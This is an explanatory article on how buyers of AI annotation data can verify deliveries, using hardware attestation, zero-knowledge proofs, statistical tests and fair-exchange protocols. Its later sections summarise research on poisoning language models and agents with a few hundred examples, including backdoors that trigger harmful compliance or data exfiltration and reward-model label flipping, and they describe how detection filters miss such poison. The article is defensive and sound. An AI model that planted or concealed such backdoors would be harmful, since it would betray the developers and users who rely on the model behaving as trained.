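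Their system, EVOLVE, sends the program's riskier operations, such as most writes to memory, through a monitor. The report contains a flag that starts at 1, and the monitor sets it to 0 if any code oversteps its permissions, for example by overwriting another operation's output. EVOLVE made requests take 7% longer on average for decision trees and 113% longer for small neural networks. They tested it on models that answer requests, not on data exports. Using it requires recompiling the program with the checks built in. A vendor can get some of the benefit now by keeping the export program short and accepting raw data only in a plain text format.

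### Who owns the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machine defeated these reports. PAL\*M, Atlas and EVOLVE leave physical attacks out of their security claims. This exclusion is reasonable when a company rents a server from a large cloud provider, whose staff have little to gain from opening it. It is hard to justify when the vendor owns the server, because the report is meant to check the vendor, and the vendor's staff can work on the machine undisturbed. If they extracted the signing key, they could produce a valid report for any program and any output.

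A report from the vendor's own server still protects the buyer against network intruders and against employees who can't get into the server room, but it is weak evidence if the buyer suspects the vendor itself.

The buyer could host the machine instead. The vendor's staff could then no longer tamper with the hardware, and the buyer would hardly need the report. The vendor would need it to check that the machine ran only the agreed program and didn't copy the raw annotations. But the buyer would have physical access to the machine, so the vendor would be risking its secrets. A vendor willing to take that risk might as well hand over the raw annotations and let the buyer rerun the program.

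A cloud provider that neither side controls is usually the best host, because a dishonest vendor would need help from someone in the data centre to tamper with the hardware. But Intel's signature shows only that a genuine Intel processor produced the report, not where that processor is. The vendor could rent a cloud server but send reports from a tampered machine in its own office. The buyer therefore needs the cloud provider to confirm that the processor named in the report is one of its own.

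### Proving the result without revealing the input

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on special hardware, so it makes no difference who owns the machine. The vendor commits to the raw annotations D and to the delivery D′, using the random numbers s and t:

c_in = H(s, D) and c_out = H(t, D′).

It then proves that it knows values D, s and t for which

c_in = H(s, D) and c_out = H(t, f(D)).

In words, the output commitment opens to the result of applying f to the data committed to in the input commitment. The buyer sees both commitments, the program f and the proof. Because the buyer has paid for the delivery, the vendor also hands over D′ and t, which the buyer checks against c_out. Only the raw annotations and s stay hidden. The vendor can use salted Merkle roots as the two commitments.

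To prove a majority vote, the vendor turns it into equations. Let 1 stand for "A is better" and 0 for "B is better". If the three labels are x, y and z, the delivered label m must satisfy

m = xy + xz + yz − 2xyz.

For the votes A, B and A, this gives 0 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so A wins. If the engineer's line changes m to 0, the equation no longer holds. The proof also has to show that each label is 0 or 1, using the equation x(x − 1) = 0 and the same for y and z. Without this rule, the vendor could enter −1, −1 and 0, and the formula would give 1, making A the winner even though none of the labels is a vote for A.

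The vendor can't simply show the buyer 200,000 solved equations, because they would reveal the labels. Let eᵢ be the difference between the delivered label and the correct one for pair i, so that every eᵢ is zero if the vendor is honest. Proving that the differences add up to zero would not be enough, since an error of +1 on one pair could cancel an error of −1 on another. The vendor instead proves that

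e₁r + e₂r² + … + eₙrⁿ = 0

for a random number r that it could not predict when it made the commitments. If any eᵢ is not zero, at most n values of r satisfy this equation. Suppose the calculation uses remainders modulo a prime of about 77 digits, a common size. For 200,000 pairs, a false result then has less than one chance in 10⁷¹ of passing. Further cryptography lets the vendor prove that the sum is zero without revealing any of its terms.

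For longer programs, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, produces the equations automatically. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how this works. The zkVM runs a program written for RISC-V, an open processor design, and after every instruction it records the contents of the registers and memory in a table. Equations then link the rows. For example, the result of an addition must equal the sum of the two inputs modulo 2³². The vendor proves that the whole table obeys the equations.

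People already use zkVMs to protect real secrets. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a proof that a quantum circuit for attacking a widely used type of cryptography stays within a stated size and passes its tests, without publishing the circuit. The program that checks the circuit publishes a SHA-256 hash of it and the limits it meets. A zkVM called SP1 divides the program's run of several billion steps into blocks of about four million instructions, proves each block and combines the proofs. An annotation vendor could do the same with a program that reads the raw annotations and publishes hashes of its input and output. The vendor would need to set SP1 to wrap its basic proofs in a second kind of proof, because the basic proofs alone do not fully hide the input.

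With a zkVM, the buyer has to trust the proof software instead of a chip maker. One missing equation can let a vendor prove something false, as the votes of −1 showed. *Revealing Semantic Gaps* tests six zkVMs for mismatches between their equations and what the instructions are supposed to do.

### What the proofs cost

Proving that simple database operations were done correctly now takes fairly little computation. *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs that the results of queries in SQL, the standard database language, are correct. On a database of a million rows, a proof took 55 seconds to make on average and 32 milliseconds to check, and was 24 kilobytes in size. TruthTable made proofs 6 to 63 times faster than earlier systems and could handle 17 of the 22 queries in a standard benchmark.

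Space and Time's *Proof of SQL* is faster still, but on a narrower range of operations. The company reports that the software can run and prove a query over more than a million rows in less than a second on NVIDIA A100 chips. Its *ZK-Proven SQL Queries* gives a more cautious figure of under three seconds. The developers warn that security audits of the code are still under way.

A majority vote over 200,000 pairs involves 600,000 rows, one per judgement. The query groups the rows by pair and adds up the votes for A, and A wins if the sum is 2 or 3. Proof of SQL supports both operations, but the sample data for its benchmark suggests the test query puts the rows into only a few groups, so a vote with 200,000 groups may take longer. The sums would also show the buyer how close each vote was. To hide that, the vendor would need a query that works on the results of another query, which the developers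 list as future work.

Proof of SQL uses its own kind of commitment instead of a Merkle tree, so a vendor that had sealed its raw annotations with SHA-256 would have to prove that the two commitments cover the same data. It could do this in a zkVM by rebuilding the trees inside the proof. With 600,000 leaves in the input and 200,000 in the output, this would require about 1.6 million hashes, which would probably take far more computation to prove than the vote. The vendor could more easily register Proof of SQL's own commitment in the public log when the judgements come in.

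A short proof is also not necessarily private. Namboothiry and colleagues emphasise speed and small proofs, whereas Gu, Fang and Nawab (2024) designed *PoneglyphDB* to keep the database confidential as well. A vendor with confidential data should check that its chosen system hides the input.

If the vendor will reveal the raw annotations, running the program again almost always takes less work than any of these methods. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the annotations must stay secret and the program does little more than filter and count. They are a poor choice for a filter that uses a large language model to find near-duplicates, since the proof would have to cover all the model's arithmetic. A trusted execution environment can run such a filter with little extra work.

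### Inputs that neither method can vouch for

Both methods start from D, and neither shows whether D is genuine. If an intruder changes two of the three labels on the dark-hallway pair before the program reads them, the program correctly counts the altered votes, and the report or proof is still valid. A vendor that made up all 600,000 judgements could also supply a valid proof that it had counted them correctly.

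Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and require a trusted outsider to certify the data's origin separately, because the attested program can't establish it. *ZKPROV* (2025) finds the same gap in proofs that a developer trained a model on particular data, because these proofs don't guarantee that the data came from an approved source. *Building Trust in AI*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, assumes that the buyer can already authenticate whoever supplies the data.

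Committing to the data earlier narrows the gap. In Proof of SQL, new data passes through the party that will later check the proofs, which computes the commitment before the data reaches the database. A buyer of annotations, or a neutral service, could similarly receive a salted hash of every judgement as soon as the annotator submits it. An intruder in the database would then have even less time to alter a judgement undetected than with hourly seals, but someone who controlled the labelling tool could still change a judgement before the tool computed its hash.

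### Moving the labelling tool inside

The vendor could address that by also running the labelling tool's server inside the protected environment. This would cover an earlier step than Laminator and PAL\*M, which both start from finished datasets. The annotator's browser would open an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment. The tool would send the prompt and the two answers, receive the choice, and sign a record of the pair, the order of the answers, the session and the label. An administrator with the database password could not then change a label without invalidating its signature.

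A single hardware report could cover many clicks. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the environment create a signing key when it starts, get one report that covers the key, and sign with the key from then on. Signing this way took between 0.2 and 5 milliseconds in their tests, so 600,000 judgements would take at most about 50 minutes of computing time, compared with four to five hours for separate hardware reports. Either is practical for a project that lasts several weeks.

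The vendor could also assign pairs to annotators inside the environment, so that a corrupt project manager can't pick a random seed that favours a bribed annotator. The vendor seals the lists of pairs and annotators before the buyer supplies the seed. The program's report shows that it used that seed and those lists.

Whoever operates the machine can still erase a day of judgements by restarting it from the previous day's copy of the database. Hourly seals in an outside log would expose this. The annotator's computer is harder to protect. A malicious browser extension could swap the two answers on the screen, so that the tool recorded an honest annotator's vote for the wrong one. The vendor could supply locked-down laptops, but that would be expensive when freelancers stay only a few weeks.

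The tool can't detect that an annotator has rented out the account, consulted a chatbot on a phone or taken a bribe. It also doesn't stop a dishonest vendor from inventing judgements. Instead of editing the database, the vendor can write a script that logs in as 400 annotators, waits 40 seconds on each pair and clicks an answer, and the tool will sign every label.

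## Proving a statistical property before the sale

A buyer wants to know what a finished dataset is like before paying for it, but has little reason to pay after seeing all of it. The vendor may therefore want to prove a single fact about the data, such as that it concentrates on certain topics, while revealing almost nothing else.

### Questioning a vendor who may lie

Computer scientists study this problem as an interactive proof about a distribution. The vendor knows the whole dataset and may lie. The buyer has a few random samples from it and asks questions. A protocol needs two properties:

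- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest vendor can convince the buyer with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no vendor can convince the buyer with probability above 1/3, whatever it answers.

Repeating the protocol brings the two probabilities close to 1 and 0. "False" here means false by a clear margin, so the protocol guarantees nothing about borderline cases.

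*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) compares two claims: that data is uniform, meaning it covers k possible values evenly, and that it is far from uniform. Suppose each prompt has one of 1,000,000 topic codes, and a vendor says its data covers all of them evenly when it covers only half. The buyer's main clue is how often a code repeats. Among s random samples, the expected number of matching pairs is about s(s − 1)/2k if the vendor is honest and twice that if it is lying. For 100 samples, those figures are 0.005 and 0.01, so the buyer will almost certainly see 100 different codes either way. For 3,000 samples they are 4.5 and 9, which is useful evidence. In general the buyer needs on the order of √k samples, which here means 1,000 times some constant.

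The vendor's answers to questions can't let the buyer test uniformity with far fewer than √k samples. The buyer knows what uniform data looks like, so it can work out what an honest vendor would answer. If some set of questions made a test with far fewer samples possible, the buyer could supply the answers itself and run the test alone, which is known to be impossible.

Help from an untrusted vendor is more valuable for other claims, such as how many different values a dataset contains. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that a buyer needs close to k samples to estimate this number alone, ignoring logarithmic factors, but only about √k with the vendor's help.

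### The guessing game

Proving that data is far from uniform takes only a constant number of samples, however large k is. Suppose a second vendor specialises in 100,000 of the million codes and covers those evenly. Canonne and colleagues' protocol works like this:

1. The buyer secretly flips a coin.
2. On heads, the buyer takes the code of a random item from the dataset. On tails, the buyer picks a random code from the full list of a million.
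3. The buyer sends the code to the vendor without revealing where it came from.
4. The vendor guesses how the coin landed, and the buyer checks the guess.

The honest vendor guesses heads whenever the code is one of its 100,000. It is wrong only if the coin lands tails and the random code is one of them, which happens 5% of the time. If the data were uniform, heads and tails would produce the same mix of codes, and no vendor could guess right more than half the time.

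The general formula uses the total variation distance between the dataset's distribution p and the reference q,

d = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + d)/2. Here d is 0.9, which gives 95%.

If the buyer plays 20 rounds and requires 16 correct guesses, the specialist passes 99.7% of the time and a vendor with uniform data passes 0.6% of the time. The buyer uses about ten samples from the dataset and would need no more even if there were a billion codes.

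The vendor's answers can also reveal very little. Canonne and colleagues combine several samples into each question, so an honest vendor almost always guesses right and its answers only repeat coin flips the buyer already knows. This protects the vendor only if the buyer follows the rules. A dishonest buyer could send codes of its own choice and learn which ones the vendor covers. Preventing this is still an open problem.

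A dataset made of 200,000 copies of one pair would easily pass a test for being far from uniform, so passing is no sign of quality. A more useful version compares the dataset with another known distribution, such as the topics in data the buyer already owns, so that the vendor proves it offers something different. Two vendors can also prove that their datasets differ from each other.

Another version proves that two features of the data are not independent. A buyer can't use it to rule out annotators who clicked at random if each pair appears only once, even though random labels don't depend on the answers. The vendor can look up the label it recorded for each pair, however the annotator chose it. It would then pass, and its claim would be true of the finished file.

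### Where the buyer's samples come from

Canonne and colleagues criticise earlier protocols for assuming that a customer already has many samples of the data it wants to buy. They suggest that if the buyer needs only a few samples, the vendor could first commit to the dataset and then supply them. The seal on a delivery could serve as the commitment, and the buyer could pick random items for the vendor to reveal, as in a spot check of a majority vote.

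In the guessing game, however, the vendor must not know which samples the buyer has. Otherwise, a vendor with uniform data would recognise the codes it had just revealed and guess right almost every time. A neutral party that holds the data, or a program in a trusted execution environment, could draw the samples instead.

If the specialist doesn't mind revealing its topics, a simpler test works. The specialist first commits to the dataset and publishes its list of 100,000 codes. Only then does the buyer choose 20 random items for the specialist to reveal. All 20 should be on the list, whereas only about two would be on it if the data were uniform.

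The buyer's samples can be confidential too, for example if they come from its users' conversations. Du and colleagues therefore study protocols with differential privacy, which uses random noise to make it hard to tell whether any one item was in the buyer's sample. They find that when the privacy requirement is strict, hiding the buyer's coin flips from the vendor gives no real advantage in protocols with one question and one answer. A buyer that needs strong privacy can't expect the savings that secret coins allow elsewhere.

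### Proving a proportion

Many buyers would rather know a proportion, such as the share of a dataset that concerns medicine. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) study a similar case in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*. In their case, a company that sells a trained model has to prove a proportion, such as the share of people in its training data who were women. They call this "property attestation" and try three methods.

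In the inference-based method, the buyer trains 1,000 models on data with known proportions, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from a model's first layer. This works well for extreme proportions and badly for middling ones. On census records, the classifier made no mistakes when the data contained no women or only women. When the target was 50% women, any proportion from 40% to 60% counted as correct. With a 5% tolerance for false acceptances, the classifier accepted only 13% of honest models at that target. A dishonest company can also fool the classifier by making small changes to the first layer. On a dataset of citations between papers, such changes worked every time until Duddu and colleagues trained the classifier to resist them. On the census data, even the improved classifier accepted up to 35% of the altered models.

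The cryptographic method splits every number x into two random-looking shares that add up to x modulo a number Q, and gives one share to each of two servers. Suppose Q is 100 and three records have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means "woman". The first server might receive 37, 82 and 5, and the second 64, 18 and 96. Each server adds up its shares modulo 100, which gives 24 and 78. These add up to 102, or 2 modulo 100, so there are two women, but neither server's shares reveal who they are. The servers then train the model on the same shares, so that the company can't substitute different data.

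The hybrid method runs the classifier first and uses the cryptographic check when a rejected company appeals. Alternatively, the buyer can set the classifier to reject few honest companies and then spot-check the companies it accepts.

| Method | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-based | At a 50% target on census data, rejects 87% of honest models if it falsely accepts 5% | About an hour of preparation on one A100 processor for the census data, reusable for the same target |
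| Cryptographic | None, if the servers follow the protocol and don't collude | 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic per model |
| Hybrid, with appeals | 5% false acceptances remain; honest companies can win on appeal | The cryptographic cost for each appeal |

The hybrid saves little for middling proportions, because most honest companies would have to appeal.

Training the model accounts for almost all of the cryptographic overhead. Checking the proportion took only about 10 megabytes of traffic. An annotation vendor has no model to train, so it needs only the proportion check, plus evidence that the shares came from the sealed dataset. It could also do the count inside a trusted execution environment, as Laminator did. Chantasantitam and colleagues favour such hardware and argue that neither inference nor zero-knowledge proofs are efficient, flexible and secure enough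 for this purpose. Their conclusion is less convincing for a simple count than for training a large model. None of these methods can verify that records tagged "medicine" are about medicine.

### Proving that data is useful

A buyer may care less about proportions than about whether the data would improve its model. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) lets a buyer with a private model and a vendor with private data calculate a score together. The vendor selects a representative subset, and the buyer challenges the vendor to prove that random items from the full dataset resemble something in the subset. The score combines how varied the subset is, how uncertain the model is about it, and how large the model's errors are. The calculation took as little as 45 seconds for a small model that recognizes handwritten digits, and under 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters.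 Large language models have billions of parameters. The buyer would also have to show the vendor the middle part of its model, or of a smaller copy.

Counting large errors as a sign of value is risky, because wrong labels cause them too. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the usual measure of error is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Reversing the label raises it to −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. A vendor could therefore raise its score by reversing labels, unless the buyer gives large errors little weight in the score. Wong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the data is authentic, and they suggest that its original source could sign it.

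*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) considers a simpler arrangement for language-model data, in which the vendor would prove in zero knowledge that a quality score exceeds an agreed threshold. The paper leaves this to future work because turning the scoring procedure into equations would be complicated.

### Commit first, then test

A valid proof can mislead if the party under test knows the test data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for certificates that a hidden model is accurate or fair. The cryptography worked, and the models did perform well on the auditor's data. But a provider that had seen this data beforehand could pass with a model that was over 99% accurate on it and less than 30% accurate on new examples from the same source. Of nine recent certification schemes reviewed in the paper, six were at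 least partly vulnerable.

Their remedy is to fix the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw n fresh examples, independently of the model and its training data, and send them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the model inside the commitment passes the test on these examples.
4. The auditor accepts only if the proof is valid. Customers can later check that the provider is still using the model in the commitment.

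To certify an error rate of at most t, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ. The probability of rejecting a model whose true rate is t or lower is then at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and the same bound applies to the probability of accepting a model whose true rate is above t + 2δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.0007. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to 7%, and the certificate guarantees a true rate of at most 9%. Halving δ while keeping the same bound takes four times as many examples. The auditor also needs new examples for each test, because the provider has now seen the old ones.

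The same rule applies to buying data. If the vendor selects the free sample, it knows in advance what the buyer will test. The vendor should seal the full dataset and send the root before the buyer chooses which items to see. By the same formula, revealing 1,000 random pairs lets the buyer estimate a proportion to within about six percentage points with 99.9% confidence. Revealing 10,000 narrows this to two points but gives away a twentieth of a 200,000-pair dataset. A vendor that dislikes the result might withdraw the dataset, reseal it and ask for another test, so the buyer should ask how many times it has done this. The buyer also has to check that the delivered dataset has the same root as the one it tested.

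### Payment against delivery

Once the two sides agree on a price, one of them has to go first. If the vendor sends the data first, the buyer may not pay, and if the buyer pays first, the vendor may send nothing or a file of nonsense. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, explains that this problem is harder with digital goods because the buyer can return a file and secretly keep a copy. The exchange can't be simultaneous either, because sending a file takes time and either side can stop halfway.

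Traditionally, a trusted third party collects the file and the money, checks the file against its description and passes both on. In the "optimistic" version by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, the third party steps in only if someone cheats or a computer crashes. Either side can force the exchange to end fairly without the other's cooperation.

A blockchain program can take over part of this role. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) describes a hash-locked payment, in which the vendor encrypts the data with a key K and sends the buyer the encrypted file and the hash H(K). The buyer locks up the payment, and the program releases it when the vendor publishes a key that matches H(K). The buyer then uses the key to decrypt the file.

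This alone doesn't stop the vendor from encrypting nonsense. The vendor can add a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file holds the right data, but this may not be the data that the buyer evaluated. *Private Data Valuation* prevents this mismatch by having the two sides value and encrypt the data in one joint calculation. A vendor that had already sealed its dataset could instead prove that the encrypted file matches the root.

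The Fair Data Exchange protocol of 2024 includes a proof of this kind, using a different type of commitment. The buyer checks the proof before locking up any money and gets a refund if the vendor doesn't publish the key in time. Khabbazian (2025), in *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency*, estimates that with the original version, 128 megabytes would have taken about 11 hours to prove and over 9 hours to check. At that rate, proving a one-gigabyte delivery would take more than three days.

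Khabbazian's version adds redundancy to the file, encrypts it with little computation and applies the computationally demanding proof only to a random selection of pieces. The proof will almost certainly fail if the vendor corrupts many pieces, and the buyer can use the redundancy to repair the file if only a few are corrupted. The work of proving and checking then hardly depends on the file's size, although the buyer has to download about twice as much data. Payment through Bitcoin's Lightning network would cost under a cent, compared with about $10 on Ethereum.

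Other protocols skip the advance proof and let the buyer complain afterwards. In *PriME-Deal* (2026), the vendor deposits a hash of the decryption key and a signed Merkle root of the encrypted file. After the vendor reveals the key, the buyer has a short time to raise a challenge. This takes less computation, but a buyer that misses the deadline can no longer object.

These fair exchange protocols are more useful between strangers than between a large AI developer and an established vendor, who probably need none of them. The developer and vendor have a contract and expect to do business again, and they can split an order into 20 instalments so that neither side risks more than a twentieth of it at a time.

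### Why a proportion reveals little about poison

The bribed annotator's 250 pairs were too few to notice in a sample, and they would barely affect an exact proportion calculated over all the pairs either. If a vendor proves that annotators preferred the first answer in exactly half of 200,000 pairs, an attacker could have reversed 125 labels in each direction without changing the result. If all 250 changes went the same way, the proportion would move by only 0.125 percentage points.

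The formula for the guessing game gives a similar limit for tests that use samples. The distance d between the clean dataset and the poisoned one is at most 250/200,000, or 0.00125. Someone who knew both datasets completely and saw one random pair would therefore have at most a 50.06% chance of identifying which dataset it came from. More samples raise that chance only slowly. Luck and colleagues state that their protocol is not meant to detect poisoned data.

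A buyer who receives the whole dataset can count the pairs on each topic, which takes seconds and requires no cryptography. Vendors also make much of their data to order, so there is often no dataset to prove anything about when the buyer signs the contract. A proof can still be useful after delivery for facts that the files don't contain. For example, if a vendor promises that licensed doctors judged at least 80% of the pairs, the buyer can't check this from the files, because they identify the annotators only by pseudonym.

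## Inspecting a delivery for poison

A buyer can inspect a delivery by reading it, relabeling parts of it and analyzing it with software. The fewer poisoned examples an attacker needs, the more thorough the inspection has to be. In several experiments since 2025, a few hundred were enough, though the number varies with the stage of training and the behavior the attacker wants from the model.

### How few examples have been enough

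Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

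Annotation vendors mostly sell data for later stages of training, such as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate demonstrations. Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. A buyer therefore can't count on a large order to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives all the later training that a commercial model goes through, and one of their backdoors weakened when they continued training on clean text.

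*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who poses as a data supplier. The attacker supplies agent traces, which are step-by-step records of an AI agent using tools or websites. The poisoned traces plant a backdoor that makes an agent trained on them send private information to an outside server. In a set of 4,000 tool-use examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 made the attack work 1% of the time, and 100 made it work 97% of the time. In a set of 45,000 web-browsing examples, the attack needed about 225 poisoned ones to have any effect and worked 99% of the time with 454. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones. Further training on clean tool-use tasks, with a reward for completing them, had almost no effect on the backdoor.

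Some vendors supply tasks for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program scores a model's answers to problems such as mathematics. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, or about 2%. After the mathematics training, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers 76% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 9% for the original model. Its mathematics improved as much as it did with clean data.

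*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs after reversing carefully chosen labels. Reversing 0.5% of them, about 510 labels, lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, and reversing 5% lowered it to 71.8. Its score for ordinary chat stayed within two points of the original. Reversing 5% of the labels at random instead gave a safety score of 92.8. A buyer who tested the reward model for safety would have noticed the drop from the targeted attack, because it was not a backdoor.

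### Attacks that need many more

Some attacks need more than a few hundred examples. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many preference pairs an attacker must add to make a model adopt a complete set of behaviours that the attacker has chosen. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest pairs the buyer already has.

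Yang, Xu and Lai derive a minimum for an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. Their result applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and training settles where the pulls balance. Let g be the total pull of the honest data at the point where the attacker wants the model to settle. Reversing one label changes the total by at most 2β, where β is a training setting, so the attacker must reverse at least

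|g| / 2β

labels to cancel g. If β is 0.1 and |g| is 200, for example, the attacker needs at least 1,000 reversals. If the buyer doubles the honest data with more of the same kind, |g| roughly doubles too, and the minimum rises to about 2,000. For some targets no set of reversals works at all.

Both analyses use simplified models in which preferences depend on a fixed list of features, but they don't contradict the experiments. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour on every kind of prompt has to outweigh the honest data on all of them, but a backdoor changes behaviour only on unusual prompts, where there may be hardly any honest data. If a delivery contains 250 poisoned pairs about dark rooms, adding 100,000 honest pairs about tax law will do little to protect the model's advice on houseplants.

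The subtle attack by Draganov and colleagues, which gives a model a hidden liking for a chosen subject, also needs a lot of poison. Its success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, and the version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000. One bribed annotator could not supply that much, but a corrupt vendor could, and so could a subcontractor who secretly had a chatbot write everything.

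### How many items to read

Suppose a share f of the items is poisoned, and a reviewer who reads a poisoned item recognises it with probability q. One random check then finds poison with probability fq and finds nothing with probability 1 − fq. If the checks are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − fq)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one poisoned item is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ.

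To have a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned item, the buyer needs to check about 3/(fq) items at random, where f is the fraction of items that are poisoned and q is the chance that a reviewer recognizes a poisoned item when reading it. If 250 of 200,000 items are poisoned, f is 0.00125. The table also gives the reading time at 40 seconds per item.

| Chance of recognising a poisoned item (q) | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time |
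|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2,400 | 27 hours |
| 0.1 | About 24,000 | 270 hours |
| 0.02 | About 120,000 | 1,330 hours |
| 0.01 | Out of reach: reading all 200,000 gives about 92% | 2,220 hours |

In the last row, the reviewer reads everything. Each of the 250 poisoned items goes undetected with probability 0.99, and all of them go undetected with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Setting q = 1 assumes that a reviewer recognizes every poisoned pair they read, which is realistic only if the text is openly malicious. For the pair in which both answers recommend an aspidistra and one adds where to buy it, q is probably close to zero. The formula also overstates how much repeated checks help. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with one mention of the garden centre will probably see nothing wrong with the next, so reading 100 such pairs may be little better than reading one. Using several reviewers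 with different backgrounds helps, as does grouping the pairs by subject so that reviewers can see a pattern.

Reviewers also flag some clean items by mistake. If they flag 1% of them, 2,400 checks at q = 1 will leave someone about 27 items to investigate, of which about 24 will be false alarms and only about three will be poisoned.

The buyer can estimate q by mixing poisoned items of its own into the reviewers' pile and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch two out of 100, the best estimate is 2%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. The estimate applies only to the kind of poison the buyer planted. The buyer must also remove the planted items before training.

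### Known-answer items

A known-answer item is a pair for which the buyer already knows the right choice, such as an aspidistra versus lavender for a dark hallway. The buyer mixes these items into the order without marking them and checks the returned labels against the known answers.

Including pairs with known answers works well against annotators who don't do the work. If one pair in 20 has a known answer, an annotator who judges 240 pairs sees 12 of them, and someone clicking at random would get all 12 right only once in 4,096 attempts. The method works badly against an annotator who has a chatbot choose, because a chatbot will get most clear-cut questions right.

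A bribed annotator is harder to catch. If one in 200 known-answer items mentions a dark room, there is only a 6% chance that any of this annotator's 12 known-answer items does. Even if one does, the annotator can answer that clear-cut question honestly and cheat only when the two answers are about equally good. The buyer can't use those close calls as known-answer items because they have no right answer.

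Malicious code is easier to catch than a bribed person, because a simple script can't tell a clear-cut question from a close call. A delivery of 200,000 pairs with the same mix would include 10,000 known-answer items, about 50 of which would mention a dark room. If an engineer's export script reversed the label on every pair that mentioned one, nearly all 50 would have the wrong label. Known-answer items go all the way from the annotator to the finished file, so they test the export as well as the people.

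An insider who knows which items have known answers can avoid poisoning them. The buyer should therefore choose these items itself, hide the list from the vendor and write new ones for each order. It can do this without the vendor's help, since it usually supplies the prompts and answers. The main cost is paying for labels it doesn't need, which would add about 5% to the bill in this example.

### Having experts relabel the data

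Relabelling can test the close calls that known-answer items have to avoid. When the buyer's experts relabel a random sample, honest disagreement hides a few hundred poisoned pairs. Relabelling detects poison much better when the buyer knows which pairs to check. Suppose the experts judge all 250 pairs in which one answer names the garden centre, and prefer that answer in about half of them. Honest annotators would probably have chosen it 125 times, give or take eight. If the delivered labels favour it 250 times, chance can't explain the difference, although a badly worded instruction still could.

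Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search among the open problems in checking training data. They expect it to be more tractable than searching for poison in general, because there may be only a few truly catastrophic behaviours. A buyer could list the subjects that worry it most, with insecure code and flattery of a hostile government near the top, and have experts relabel everything in the delivery that touches on them. The list would probably leave out less serious subjects, such as garden centres, so the search could miss poison involving them.

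Comparing each annotator's judgements with those of colleagues on the same pairs uses a similar idea without outside experts.

### Statistical tests and model-based filters

Software can check every item, which experts rarely have time to do. Statistical outlier tests flag items that differ from the rest. Model-based filters use a language model to flag items that seem harmful or suspicious. How well each method works depends on whether poison differs from honest data in the way the method assumes.

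*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of poison detection on data close to what vendors sell. The test set mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics problems. The tests covered three text outlier detectors, applied to the questions, the answers or both, and a language model that judged quality. Most of these set-ups found none of the poison, because the poisoned examples read like ordinary problems with ordinary solutions.

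*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with images and their captions. Its premise is that an attacker can disguise individual examples, but together they must still push the model in the same direction, which may leave a pattern across the dataset. The filter measures, for instance, whether pictures that look alike have similar captions and whether certain phrases recur unusually often. It ranks the examples on several such measures and identifies those near the top of more than one ranking. It then determines how many to remove without being given the amount of poison.

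Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best earlier filter in the comparison removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. But in one case the new filter removed 91% of the poisoned examples and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the filter fails, and several would worry a buyer of annotations:

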